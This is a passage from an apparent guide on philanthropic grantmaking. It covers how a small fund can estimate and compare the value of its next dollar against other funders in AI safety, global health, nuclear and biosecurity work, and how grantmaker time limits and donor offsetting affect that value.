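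Errors of this kind also never make a grant's value negative, but real grants can do harm. In the discussion under Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Parikh said that quite a few grants that seem marginal to some managers seem harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. A manager who sees such disagreement about grants just below the funding line should value the next dollar at less than the average score suggests.

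### When staff time runs out before money

A ranked list shows what the next dollar would buy only if somebody has time to evaluate the next application. Michael Aird, who helped manage the EA Infrastructure Fund, guessed that it spent about one hour for every $10,000 it granted. At that rate, Alder's managers need 100 hours to grant $1,000,000 and another 30 to fund the second cohort. If they have only 100 hours, they won't evaluate the cohort, and the next dollar will buy nothing this year, even though the list puts the cohort at 6 units per $1,000.

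Much larger funders have the same problem. The Coefficient Giving staff member who expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in a first year also said, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that when the job stays empty the millions usually "will just sit in an account for another year". At Aird's rate, granting $30 million would take 3,000 hours, more than one person works in a year, so Coefficient's grantmakers presumably spend much less time per dollar by making larger grants.

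Julian Hazell (2026) describes the shortage in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. Hazell regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its bar, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. By Hazell's quick estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. Hazell and Coefficient were both trying to attract people to the profession, but a former insider's report of specific delays is better evidence than a general appeal for staff.

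Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The Fund's part-time recommenders, he argued, spend a month or two looking into groups like these and then move millions of dollars to those that seem good and underfunded. He reasoned that Coefficient could do the same without many new staff if this works, and that if it is too hard to do well in that time, the Fund is doing harm and should stop.

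In its reply, Coefficient gave four reasons for such gaps. Only two concern staff time: the queue for renewals and the lack of time to re-investigate grantees. Another commenter added that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

The reply also answered Alexander's dilemma more directly. The new staff would probably spend most of their time deciding what the field lacks and recruiting founders to provide it, which takes far longer than judging the applications that come in. Alexander's point still matters for a small fund. If a group that Coefficient already supports is looking for a second funder, Alder's managers can probably make a reasonable decision in a few hours, because Coefficient has already done much of the investigation. They would need much more time to judge a group that nobody has examined.

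Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted Coefficient's claim that more grantmakers would find enough good things to fund. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 evaluate grants for it, there are about 28 people per grantmaker, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grant. Abramovitch expected one grantmaker to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. That is a fair correction, but it makes the case for more staff depend on how well they create new projects.

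The public evidence on that is thin. A third commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the field had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, and wanted proof that funders can fix this by recruiting founders. Hazell's best-known example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. That growth is impressive, but the students had the idea themselves, so MATS is better evidence that a funder can spot a good project early than that it can invent one. Hazell says many of the other successes are too sensitive to publish.

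Coefficient can't easily solve its staffing problem by hiring less selectively. More than 1,500 people applied for its advertised jobs, and some commenters asked why it didn't hire slightly weaker candidates rather than leave money idle. Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from 2021 to 2023, had tried something similar. Managers who seemed less strong made more work for the chair, who had to reread applications before trusting their summaries. The chair's time was already the fund's scarcest.

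In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026), Parikh argues that the discussion puts too much weight on "evaluator hours". Parikh thinks a bigger obstacle to distributing billions of dollars well is that the field rarely notices important things it has underrated and then acts on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this, in Parikh's view, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and because past commitments make it hard for them to change direction. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied mostly on people who did other work in the field and made grants on the side.

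That arrangement had its own problems, which Bergal saw as the fund grew. Even so, Parikh's argument is a useful check on a fund that plans to hire. Alder's managers could ask how they would use another 50 hours. If they would examine promising applications waiting in the queue, staff time is the limit. If they would only read more applications like the ones they already reject, they need better ideas or better applicants, and neither new staff nor new money will raise the value of the next dollar much.

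EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in the same month. It is betting that a great deal of money will arrive soon and that the field has too few organisations to use it, so the fund aims to start more. Coefficient, Parikh and EA Funds disagree about what the field is short of, but none thinks it is mainly short of money. A small fund can still be short of money when the field isn't, if its applicants are people the large funders don't reach.

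Managers can learn a lot by asking one another what they would have done with a much bigger budget. In June 2021, someone asked the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, who had just granted about $1.2 million to 26 applicants, how much they would have granted with $5 million, $10 million or $20 million. Michelle Hutchinson guessed the same amount, partly for lack of time to look at more applications, and Buck Shlegeris said he would not have granted more either. Max Daniel described a "paradoxical" effect, in which a much richer fund might have made fewer grants that round because its managers would have spent less time on existing applications and more on recruiting colleagues and finding larger projects.

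One manager said that more money in the fund would add little to their own impact, because they already knew donors who would nearly always pay for a project on request. The fund helped by attracting applications and providing second opinions from colleagues, and extra donations did little to improve either. Most small funds have no such donors, but it's worth checking. If one of Alder's managers could get the second cohort funded with a phone call, the cohort would not depend on a gift to Alder, and the 6 units would overstate the gift's value.

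These answers came when money was plentiful. As late as the second half of 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund considered project ideas and founders a bigger constraint than funding. Then FTX collapsed, and *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported that in 2023, AI safety funders went from having money left over to having too little within a month or two. That account rested mostly on word of mouth, though the Long-Term Future Fund's rising threshold that year supports it. A manager who last checked a year ago what limits the fund should check again before advising donors.

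### Signs that a fund has passed its useful size

A growing balance is the easiest sign to check. Dividing the uncommitted balance by average monthly grants gives the number of months the fund could continue without another gift. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, it had about $3.7 million left, enough for about 37 months at its 2025 rate of $1.2 million a year in grants. That was far more than it needed by the standard its managers had described in 2023, when they said they smoothed spending over months and generally not over years because a public fund can't invest its reserves as well as individual donors or large foundations can.

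A large balance can have innocent causes, such as a big gift in December or a grant awaiting legal review. If the balance keeps rising for several quarters while the managers are still asking for donations, they should at least tell donors how long the next gift is likely to go unspent.

A falling bar is harder to notice, because each grant looks only slightly worse than the one before. Open Philanthropy used a method that offers some protection. It defined its bar by specific past grants that its investigators knew well, and told them to fund anything at least as good. Alder's managers could keep on file three or four old proposals that narrowly missed the bar, and compare each new borderline grant with them. If the fund now regularly pays for things worse than proposals it once rejected, its bar has fallen, regardless of the scores it gives them.

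A fund's acceptance rate is a much weaker guide. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 16% of applications in 2020 (34 of 211) and 30% in the year to March 2023. Its managers might have lowered their standards or received better applications, and Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined.

The fund did get slower. In little more than two years, its applications rose about fourfold and the money it granted rose sevenfold, from $1.3 million to $9.1 million. Most of its managers worked only three to ten hours a week, and they had switched from three fixed rounds a year to accepting applications at any time, which gave them many more deadlines to track. The median reply between January 2022 and April 2023 took 29 days, but the mean across all applications was 54 days, which suggests that a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal still thought the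 switch was right because it brought in applications that no other funder was seeing.

A fund that replies slowly can lose its best applicants, who are the most likely to have other offers. Its list of near misses can also be misleading, because the strongest applicants may have withdrawn before anyone scored them. The fund's next dollar then looks worse than it would at a faster organisation.

Investigations can also become less thorough as a fund grows. By 2023 a single manager looked at most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, with the chair giving a second opinion, and Bergal felt that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, said that when managers had little time, they relied on personal networks and on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant, so people they already knew were much more likely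 to get money. She said they also funded individuals more readily than ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess.

A fund that borrows the anchor's opinions in this way is losing its main reason to exist, since its donors could get much the same grants by giving wherever the anchor recommends. But a short investigation isn't always a bad sign, because a funder with more money than staff may do more good by deciding quickly and accepting some bad grants. In a June 2026 comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Hazell wrote that AI safety funders in general seemed to be accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Managers can test whether they are deciding too quickly by giving a few decided applications to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome, and counting how often the two decisions differ.

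Slow decisions and thin investigations are signs that staff are overloaded, but they don't show what an extra dollar would do. In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was both slow and short of money. Its managers had already scored applications that they would have funded with a larger budget, so a new gift could have gone straight to one of those. If a fund's balance is rising while its replies get slower, a new gift will probably go unspent until the fund has granted the money it already has.

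## Comparing your next dollar with the alternatives

Once Alder's managers have estimated how much good their own next dollar would do, they need to estimate the same for another funder's. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the usual rule, which is to fund the option where the next dollar does the most good until it would do more good elsewhere. If every donor did this, all the funds would eventually have the same bar for making a grant.

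Suppose Birch can make only $200,000 more in grants worth 9 units per $1,000. After those, it has $250,000 of grants worth 7 units per $1,000, and then a long list worth 5. Donors are about to give Alder another $600,000.

| Where the $600,000 goes | Units of good |
|---|---|
| All to Alder | 3,000 |
| All to Birch | 4,300 |
| $450,000 to Birch, then $150,000 to Alder | 4,450 |

The split does best because Birch's grants, at 5, are worse than Alder's second fellowship cohort, at 6. A grantmaker who advises donors to give elsewhere should therefore state the amount beyond which the advice no longer holds, which here is $450,000.

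The rule assumes that each further dollar does less good than the last. That is false for a project that can't begin until it has $200,000, since the first $100,000 buys nothing on its own. In that case, managers should compare whole grants. The rule also assumes that the two funds measure good in the same units and agree about what is good, which most funds have never checked.

### How Coefficient Giving and GiveWell compare their bars

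Coefficient Giving and GiveWell have made this comparison for their work in global health. GiveWell states a programme's value as a multiple of a benchmark, which *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) describes as giving cash with no conditions to people in extreme poverty. A programme at 8x does eight times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

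Coefficient's unit is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its staff assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100x. They also value a year of healthy life at $100,000. A grant at 2,000x therefore saves a year of healthy life for every $50, or raises four people's incomes by 1% for a year with every dollar.

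To translate between the two units, the organisations evaluated samples of each other's grants in 2022 and again in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that they nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, with Coefficient's estimates averaging 1.11 times GiveWell's. On Coefficient's own grants, many of which pay for research or policy work with a small chance of a large success, Coefficient's estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about 3 times in 2025. Different researchers looked at different grants each time, so it's hard to tell what caused the jump. Coefficient gave both organisations' views equal weight and raised its translation factor from 1.18 to 1.6.

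It also made a smaller correction. Coefficient weights health benefits 25% more heavily than GiveWell does, relative to income, so a GiveWell grant gains in translation if more of its benefit is to health. Coefficient had assumed that health made up 50% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, and a review of a sample put it at 77%. The two changes multiply:

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) ÷ (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5) ≈ 1.36 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

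Under the new conversion, 9x in GiveWell's units equalled about 2,000x in Coefficient's, up from about 1,390x under the old one. This made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, though the programmes themselves hadn't changed, and brought 9x up to Coefficient's bar at the time, 2,000x. Coefficient committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.

Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised that commitment to $1 billion and cut its own bar to 1,000x, mostly because it expected much more money to arrive in later years. At the December conversion rate that is the 4.5x mentioned earlier, against GiveWell's 6x, so GiveWell's weakest grants still looked about a third better than Coefficient's. But that comparison depends heavily on whose judgement of Coefficient's own grants is right:

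| Whose judgement decides | Translation factor | GiveWell's 6x in Coefficient's units |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's researchers | 1.11 | about 925x |
| Both, weighted equally | 1.6 | about 1,330x |
| GiveWell's researchers | about 3 | about 2,500x |

In the first row, GiveWell's marginal grant falls short of Coefficient's 1,000x bar, so money should move away from GiveWell. In the last row, Coefficient should probably have sent GiveWell even more. This is the most careful published comparison of two funders' bars, in a field that has randomised trials and death rates. Even so, an $825 million increase depended on how much weight to give the other funder's opinion.

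Coefficient's staff warn readers not to take the estimates literally. In December they aimed to give GiveWell slightly more than their calculations implied, because they guessed they were mildly biased towards their own work. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons, because estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions".

A funder's stated bar can also differ from the value of its marginal grants. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that GiveWell works down something close to a single ranked list, while their own organisation gave programme staff annual budgets and often deferred to their judgement on how to spend them. About 75% of its projected in-house global health spending for 2024 came from budgets promised in earlier years, and they expected some individual grants to fall below the bar. Anyone comparing two funds should ask to see the last few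 grants each approved.

Grantmakers can still differ in their values after they have calculated the returns. Alexander Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants because they balance Coefficient's riskier ones. Otis Reid, who helped make the same decision, thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that.

### Flat curves and steep ones

Two funders who agree on today's marginal values still need to know how quickly those values will fall as they give more. Berger and Oehlsen gave two reasons why the value of giving to GiveWell's grants falls slowly. Much of GiveWell's marginal money goes to delivering health products such as preventive drugs, which a programme can extend to the next district at a similar cost, whereas research and advocacy depend on a limited number of capable people. GiveWell also has many other donors, who pay for its best grants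 first, so Coefficient's money funds grants further down the list, which are similar in value. In farm animal welfare, by contrast, few others give, and some of the best grants would go unfunded without Coefficient.

Economists often describe such curves with a single exponent, like the 0.7 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's curve. A larger exponent means a steeper fall. In 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns with an exponent of 0.375. An exponent of 1 gives logarithmic returns, where each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good.

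| Power | Value of the next dollar after funding doubles | Growth in funding that halves the value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 77% | 6.3 times |
| 0.7 | 62% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 2 times |

The last column shows why Coefficient's giving to GiveWell varies so much. Coefficient cut its support from $350 million for one year to $100 million a year when its bar roughly doubled in 2023, then raised it to several times that amount when the bar halved in 2026.

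GiveWell's figures allow a rough test of the flat curve. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, about 2.4 times as much. Starting from a threshold of 8x, the flat curve predicts a new threshold of about 5.8x and the logarithmic curve predicts about 3.3x. GiveWell chose 6x, close to the flat curve's prediction. The match is partly luck, because GiveWell lowered its threshold before Coefficient announced the $1 billion and had doubled its research staff in two years, which lets it find more good grants at any level of funding. Even so, the logarithmic curve looks much too steep for bednets and vaccines.

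Work on existential risk is mostly research and advocacy, so its returns probably diminish faster as funding grows. A fund in this field that redirects even a modest sum should recheck its comparison soon afterwards.

### Coefficient's advice to other donors

Coefficient acknowledged that a $1 billion commitment lowers the value of everyone else's next gift to GiveWell. It called some redirection by other donors "perfectly rational" but thought it would be a mistake to overdo it. It said the news should not affect donors' choice between GiveWell and Coefficient's other global health work, because it was trying to keep the value of the next dollar equal across the two. It also argued that giving now would help GiveWell and its programmes grow enough to handle larger sums later.

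The change from 8x to 6x means a marginal gift does 25% less good than before. It gives donors a reason to switch only if their best alternative is worth between 6x and 8x in GiveWell's units. Few donors can measure their alternatives that finely, so in practice most had little reason to move. Coefficient had an interest in advising donors to stay, since its plan relies on them continuing to give after its one-off surge, but the arithmetic supports that advice.

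If Coefficient does ensure that the next dollar would do about as much good in any programme it funds, donors have little to gain from choosing carefully among those programmes. The larger gains are then in work that Coefficient has not found or does not want to fund.

### Why existential risk has no such yardstick

GiveWell can check its estimates against trials that count deaths. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out that nobody can run a trial on human extinction, because it would require multiple worlds. The piece, written some years before it was published, reviews ten ways to set a bar for grants against existential risk and recommends only two without reservation. These are estimating intermediate results, such as research insights or policy meetings, and looking for thresholds so extreme that they settle a decision.

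The obvious unit for comparison is the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, or one chance in 10,000. When someone asked members of the effective altruism community in 2021 what they would pay for a basis point, Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund answered $100 million to $1 billion, another respondent $3.5 billion, and NunoSempere more than $70 billion. Open Philanthropy had once used a figure equivalent to $20 billion.

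Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions: what averting a catastrophe is worth, how much one could pay before global health became the better buy, and how cheaply the best available projects reduce the risk. NunoSempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but cost under $500 in a shop. A donor choosing among existential-risk projects needs the price, which answers the third question. The $20 billion figure seems to answer the second, so a project that costs $10 billion per basis point might beat bednets and still be a terrible use of a fund's money.

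NunoSempere offers three thresholds for the shop price:

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | If a project is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| All the field's money buys an end to the risk | $4.2 million | Fund it eagerly |
| Technical AI safety research | $27 million | Fund it |
| A worldwide emergency effort | $3.2 billion | Keep considering it |

For the first figure, NunoSempere divides the field's total capital, estimated at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. The third figure is based on a hypothetical in which 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. If a project costs more per basis point than this third figure, even all of humanity could not afford to solve the problem that way.

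The middle row is the one a fund could use, but it's by far the least certain. Suppose 2,000 people have worked on AI safety for five years at $100,000 a year each, for a total of $1 billion. If together they reduced existential risk by 0.2%, each basis point cost $50 million. But NunoSempere's range for the reduction runs from 0.01% to 2%, and the resulting cost per basis point runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. That is a factor of almost 700, while Alder's case for Birch rests on a ratio of 9 to 6. NunoSempere also acknowledges that AI safety work may have done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

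The first threshold also goes out of date as the field gets richer. Doubling the field's capital doubles the price at which a grant deserves eager support, so an evaluator still using the original figure in late 2026 would be too strict.

NunoSempere first planned to use another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, as a benchmark. This didn't work, partly because the value of the fund's next dollar varied from year to year and fell steeply as its budget grew, and partly because its managers spent only about an hour on each grant. Using other funders as benchmarks also risks circular reasoning. If one funder rejects a project because a second did, and the second had been waiting to see what the first thought, neither has learned anything about the project.

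### Rules of thumb and expert opinion

When managers can't estimate the value of a project, they can at least ask how crowded its field is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for research and similar work. If a field's problems vary widely in difficulty and people solve the easier ones first, each doubling of effort should yield about the same additional benefit. He uses "law" as in Moore's law, to mean a decent first approximation.

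If the total good done in an area is a × ln(F), where F is the area's funding and a measures how important and solvable its problems are, the next dollar is worth a ÷ F. So if two areas have the same a and one has a tenth of the funding, its next dollar does ten times as much good. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) uses this reasoning to compare AI safety with efforts to make AI good for animals. It assumes that an AI aligned with human wishes has an 80% chance of being good for animals too, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Because efforts to make AI good for animals get much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, it concludes that the next dollar does more good there.

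The argument doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but it assumes that money works equally well on both problems. A field may have little money because it has few useful projects, in which case a ÷ F greatly overstates what the next dollar would buy.

Surveys of experts can help find such cases. According to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted before a summit in 2026, AI safety is short of talent rather than funding. This suggests more money for AI safety would do less than the size of the risk implies, unless it goes towards finding and training people. But the respondents mostly work on AI, so they are better placed to say what AI safety lacks than to compare it with nuclear policy.

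Experts can also score research areas for importance and for how much a given sum would achieve. Like the Long-Term Future Fund's scores, these rank the options without showing how many times better one is than another. They also usually describe whole areas, while a funder needs to know about the next grant.

### Scoring each other's marginal grants

Two funds can avoid some of these problems by doing what Coefficient and GiveWell did. If both grants are for AI fellowships, the funds don't need to know whether AI safety costs $2 million or $1 billion per basis point, because that uncertainty affects both grants equally and cancels out of the ratio.

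Suppose Alder and Birch each pick five grants close to their funding lines and score all ten. Birch's managers give their own five an average of 9 and Alder's five an average of 5, so they think Birch's are 1.8 times as good. Alder's managers give both sets a 6. Weighting the two opinions equally means multiplying the ratios and taking the square root:

√(1.8 × 1.0) ≈ 1.34, and 6 × 1.34 ≈ 8

Birch's next dollar is now worth about 8 of Alder's units per $1,000, down from 9. A gift of $100,000 would still do more good at Birch (800 units) than at Alder (600 units), but redirecting it would now do less good than giving it to Alder if less than 75% of the money reached Birch. Birch's second group of grants falls from 7 units per $1,000 to about 6.2, which is so close to Alder's 6 that the managers should probably recommend Birch for the first $200,000 only.

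Where possible, the managers should score the applications without knowing which fund each came from. They should also include some that neither fund supported, since both funds may favor the same kind of applicant. This would take a small fund perhaps two days, and the managers would learn more from it than from another month refining their own scores.

### Money for nuclear risk

Ten scores are harder to compare when half the grants concern AI and half concern nuclear war. But funding differs most between causes, and nuclear risk is the most striking example.

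Toma, a former head of a network of peace funders, reports in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that private philanthropy spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, of which the MacArthur Foundation provided about $15 million (32%). *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* puts MacArthur's recent share at roughly half. The two estimates probably cover different years and define nuclear work differently, but MacArthur was an anchor funder by either one.

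In 2021 MacArthur told its grantees that it was leaving. According to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, outside evaluators had found no "clear line of sight" to the programme's medium- and long-term goals in the time allowed. MacArthur gave grantees three years' notice and $30 million in closing grants. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it made the last of these grants in 2022. By then the programme had paid $130.2 million to 94 organisations.

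The foundation's exit is only weak evidence that nuclear grants don't work. MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that it stopped because it would not reach its ambitious goals by the deadline it had set. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that experts had worked on weapons-usable material since the 1960s and that it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation within five to ten years. A grant can miss a foundation's ten-year target and still reduce the chance of war by more than the next AI fellowship would.

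How much MacArthur's exit raises the value of the next dollar depends on which spending is counted in the field's total. If returns are logarithmic, taking $15 million from a $47 million field makes the next dollar worth 47% more. Counting the roughly $10 million a year that Toma expected Longview to bring in reduces the gain to 12%. And if governments spend, say, $4 billion a year on work that reduces nuclear risk in much the same way, including that money reduces the gain to less than 0.5%.

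Toma would reject that last calculation. The US government spends $63.4 billion a year in this area, but it pursues narrow national security aims that can conflict with humanity's interests, and private money pays for people who can challenge it. This argument is persuasive for independent analysis and unofficial diplomacy, but less so for securing nuclear material, where governments already do much of what a philanthropist would want.

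Small donors could do little about the gap directly. The managers of a Founders Pledge fund that saves money for future opportunities asked whether to step in, and its researchers concluded that a grant of $1,500 to $2,000 to a group working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic. The fund helped pay for Toma's report instead.

Founders Pledge, Longview and a foundation called PAX sapiens have since set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, whose first open call drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which shared $5.44 million. The awards ranged from $190,000 for talks between China and the West to $680,000 for crisis-management tools. Carnegie, one of the field's largest remaining funders, announced $8.2 million of its own nuclear grants on the same day.

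Donors can support this work through Longview Philanthropy's fund. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes grants for policy research, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for experts who may enter government. One of the fund's two managers, Carl Robichaud, led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade. Longview says the consortium funded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. The unfunded remainder is larger than the entire field's philanthropic funding in a typical year.

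That is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of value, since Longview is raising money and "promising" could cover a wide range. The score of the thirteenth-best proposal would be more useful. The fund is next in line for an outside evaluation by Giving What We Can, which aimed to finish by December 2026. Giving What We Can chose it partly because, of the eight catastrophic-risk evaluators it approached, only Longview was available and ready. Even if the evaluation is favorable, Giving What We Can does not expect to send all of that quarter's catastrophic-risk donations to the fund, because its donors disagree about which risks matter most.

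### When an AI fund should recommend another cause

To argue from neglectedness, we apply a returns curve to the funding totals. Manifund expected about $1,852 million for AI safety in 2026, roughly 39 times the nuclear figure. For biosecurity, $200 million is a fair guess, given Coefficient's $150 million. The table shows how good nuclear or biosecurity work would have to be, compared with AI safety work at the same level of funding, for the next dollar to do more good there today.

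| Returns curve | Nuclear | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (power of 1) | 2.5% as good | 11% as good |
| Power of 0.7 | 8% | 21% |
| Power of 0.375, as for GiveWell | 25% | 43% |

On the logarithmic curve, someone could think AI is thirty times as important as nuclear risk and still prefer to give the next dollar to nuclear policy. On the flattest curve, the same person should strongly prefer AI. People who disagree about AI and nuclear risk usually argue about probabilities, but the shape of the curve can matter just as much, and there is far less evidence about it.

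The usual reply is that a larger risk justifies more funding. If AI work is 39 times as valuable at equal funding and returns are logarithmic, it should have 39 times the money, as it does now. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues for spending much more. At the values of life that economists commonly use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones models, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, while the field has less than $2 billion in philanthropic money.

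Jones gives a good reason to want far more total spending on AI risk, if the spending works, but he doesn't show where the next philanthropic dollar should go. His figure is what safety is worth to society, like the $6,000 that the headphones are worth to their owner. A similar calculation for nuclear war or pandemics would also justify spending much more than the world does now. If all three fields get too little money, a donor still has to ask which one has the best unfunded grant.

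Nuclear work may also be worth more than its direct effect on extinction suggests. Toma cites Robichaud's view that governments recovering from a nuclear war might rely on AI in riskier ways or break the taboo on biological weapons. Some of Longview's nuclear grants fund research on how AI affects nuclear stability. A donor who came to Alder because of AI might be happy to fund that work.

Alder's managers have already scored grants in all three causes, which gives them better evidence than the funding totals. They gave the nuclear hotlines study 16 units per $1,000 and the DNA-synthesis pilot 22, against 6 for the second fellowship cohort. A nuclear fund's next grant therefore beats the cohort if it's more than about 38% as good as the hotlines study, and a biosecurity fund's next grant beats it if it's more than about 27% as good as the pilot. Both seem likely for a specialist fund that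 has had to turn away strong proposals. The scores depend on the managers' view of how the risks compare, however. If they have overrated nuclear risk by a factor of two, the hotlines study's score falls to 8 and the next nuclear grant has to be more than 75% as good.

A fund that makes only AI grants has no such reference points and would have to create some. It could ask Longview for five proposals that the consortium liked but couldn't afford, and have someone who knows nuclear policy score them alongside five AI applications that fell just below the fund's own cutoff. If the nuclear proposals still score higher when the managers halve their estimate of nuclear risk, the managers should recommend the nuclear fund. If halving the estimate reverses the result, they can still show donors both lists and explain which belief the choice depends on.

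## How other funders respond to a gift

In the examples so far, a $100,000 gift to Birch has always left Birch's grantees with another $100,000 to spend. But a larger funder may respond by giving the same grantees less, which is called offsetting. Part of the gift then in effect pays for whatever that funder does with the savings, which can remove most of the advantage of sending a donor to Birch.

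### Alice, Bob and the worm charity

Holden Karnofsky described the problem on GiveWell's blog in 2014 and called it the "giver's dilemma". Suppose Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use $100,000, and each is willing to give the whole amount. If Alice hears that Bob is about to give, she will want to keep her money for her second choice, and Bob will think the same about Alice. Each has a reason to keep quiet and wait for the other to pay.

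Karnofsky preferred that the two donors be honest and give $50,000 each. If both expect an even split, neither has much to gain from secrecy. In the comments, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that donors with similar values could do even better if one paid for the whole charity and the other funded the next best charity they could find together. By pooling what they know, they would probably choose a better second charity than either would alone, although they'd have to trust each other's judgement.

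That year GiveWell faced a real version of the dilemma. A donor told its staff about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats people for parasitic worms. The staff thought SCI should raise no more than $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to raise up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's million towards its target, it would have steered about $1 million less to SCI from other funders, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same total as without the donor's gift. If the donor had said nothing until everyone else had given, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million.

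GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two, and the donor accepted this as fair. Half of the $1 million gift was therefore offset, and SCI's total rose by $500,000.

A midpoint gives a donor with $1 million as much say as all the donors GiveWell was advising, who had about $3.3 million to give to SCI. David Barry, a reader, proposed weighting the two totals by the money behind them:

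(3.3 × 6.3 + 1 × 7.3) ÷ 4.3 ≈ 6.53

SCI would then get $6.53 million, and the donor's million would add only about $230,000. Barry also tried averaging the totals that each side wanted, $6.3 million and $8.3 million, which gives $6.77 million. That is close to the actual compromise, but the method rewards exaggeration. A donor who claimed SCI should have $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with a gift of $1 million. The formula using $7.3 million avoids this flaw because that figure depends on how much the donor can give.

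GiveWell also had to decide when Good Ventures should announce its grants. Individuals do most of their giving in December. If Good Ventures had waited until January, it could have topped up every charity to its exact target, but then an individual's choice of charity would have made no difference, because each dollar given to one would have freed a dollar of Good Ventures' money for another. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before the giving season. Karnofsky accepted that some offsetting would still happen later, since a charity that raises a lot this year may get a smaller recommendation next year. Alder's managers should watch for the same delayed effect, because a gift to Birch in December could easily lead to a smaller grant from the anchor the following summer.

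### Filling the gap, matching it or splitting it

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for a funder like Good Ventures, which could have given GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million by the next year. The table shows what the funder would do under each policy if a charity needs $1 million and Alice gives it $100,000.

| Large funder's policy | It gives, without Alice | It gives, with Alice | Alice raises the total by | Share of her gift offset |
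|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $0 | 100% |
| Match her dollar for dollar | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −100% |
| Pay a fixed half | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 0% |

A funder that fills the gap makes sure the charity gets everything it needs, and spends no more than it has to. But Alice then has no reason to give. GiveWell's staff admitted that most donors wouldn't notice this, but didn't want to offer advice that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

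Matching doubles Alice's usual incentive, but the large funder then has to follow the small donors. If many of them give to a mediocre charity, the funder's money goes there too, and if they give little in some year, so does the funder.

With a fixed split, Alice's gift raises the total by exactly what she gives. This works only if the large funder doesn't set its share by forecasting what donors like Alice will give, since it would then still be filling the gap they leave. However, a fixed split may leave some good programmes without money that the large funder could easily have provided.

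GiveWell chose to split, with an exception for the most valuable gaps, and calculated its recommendation like this:

1. It added up the gaps it considered "must-fund", which came to $24.9 million. Good Ventures would pay all of this, whatever the effect on other donors.
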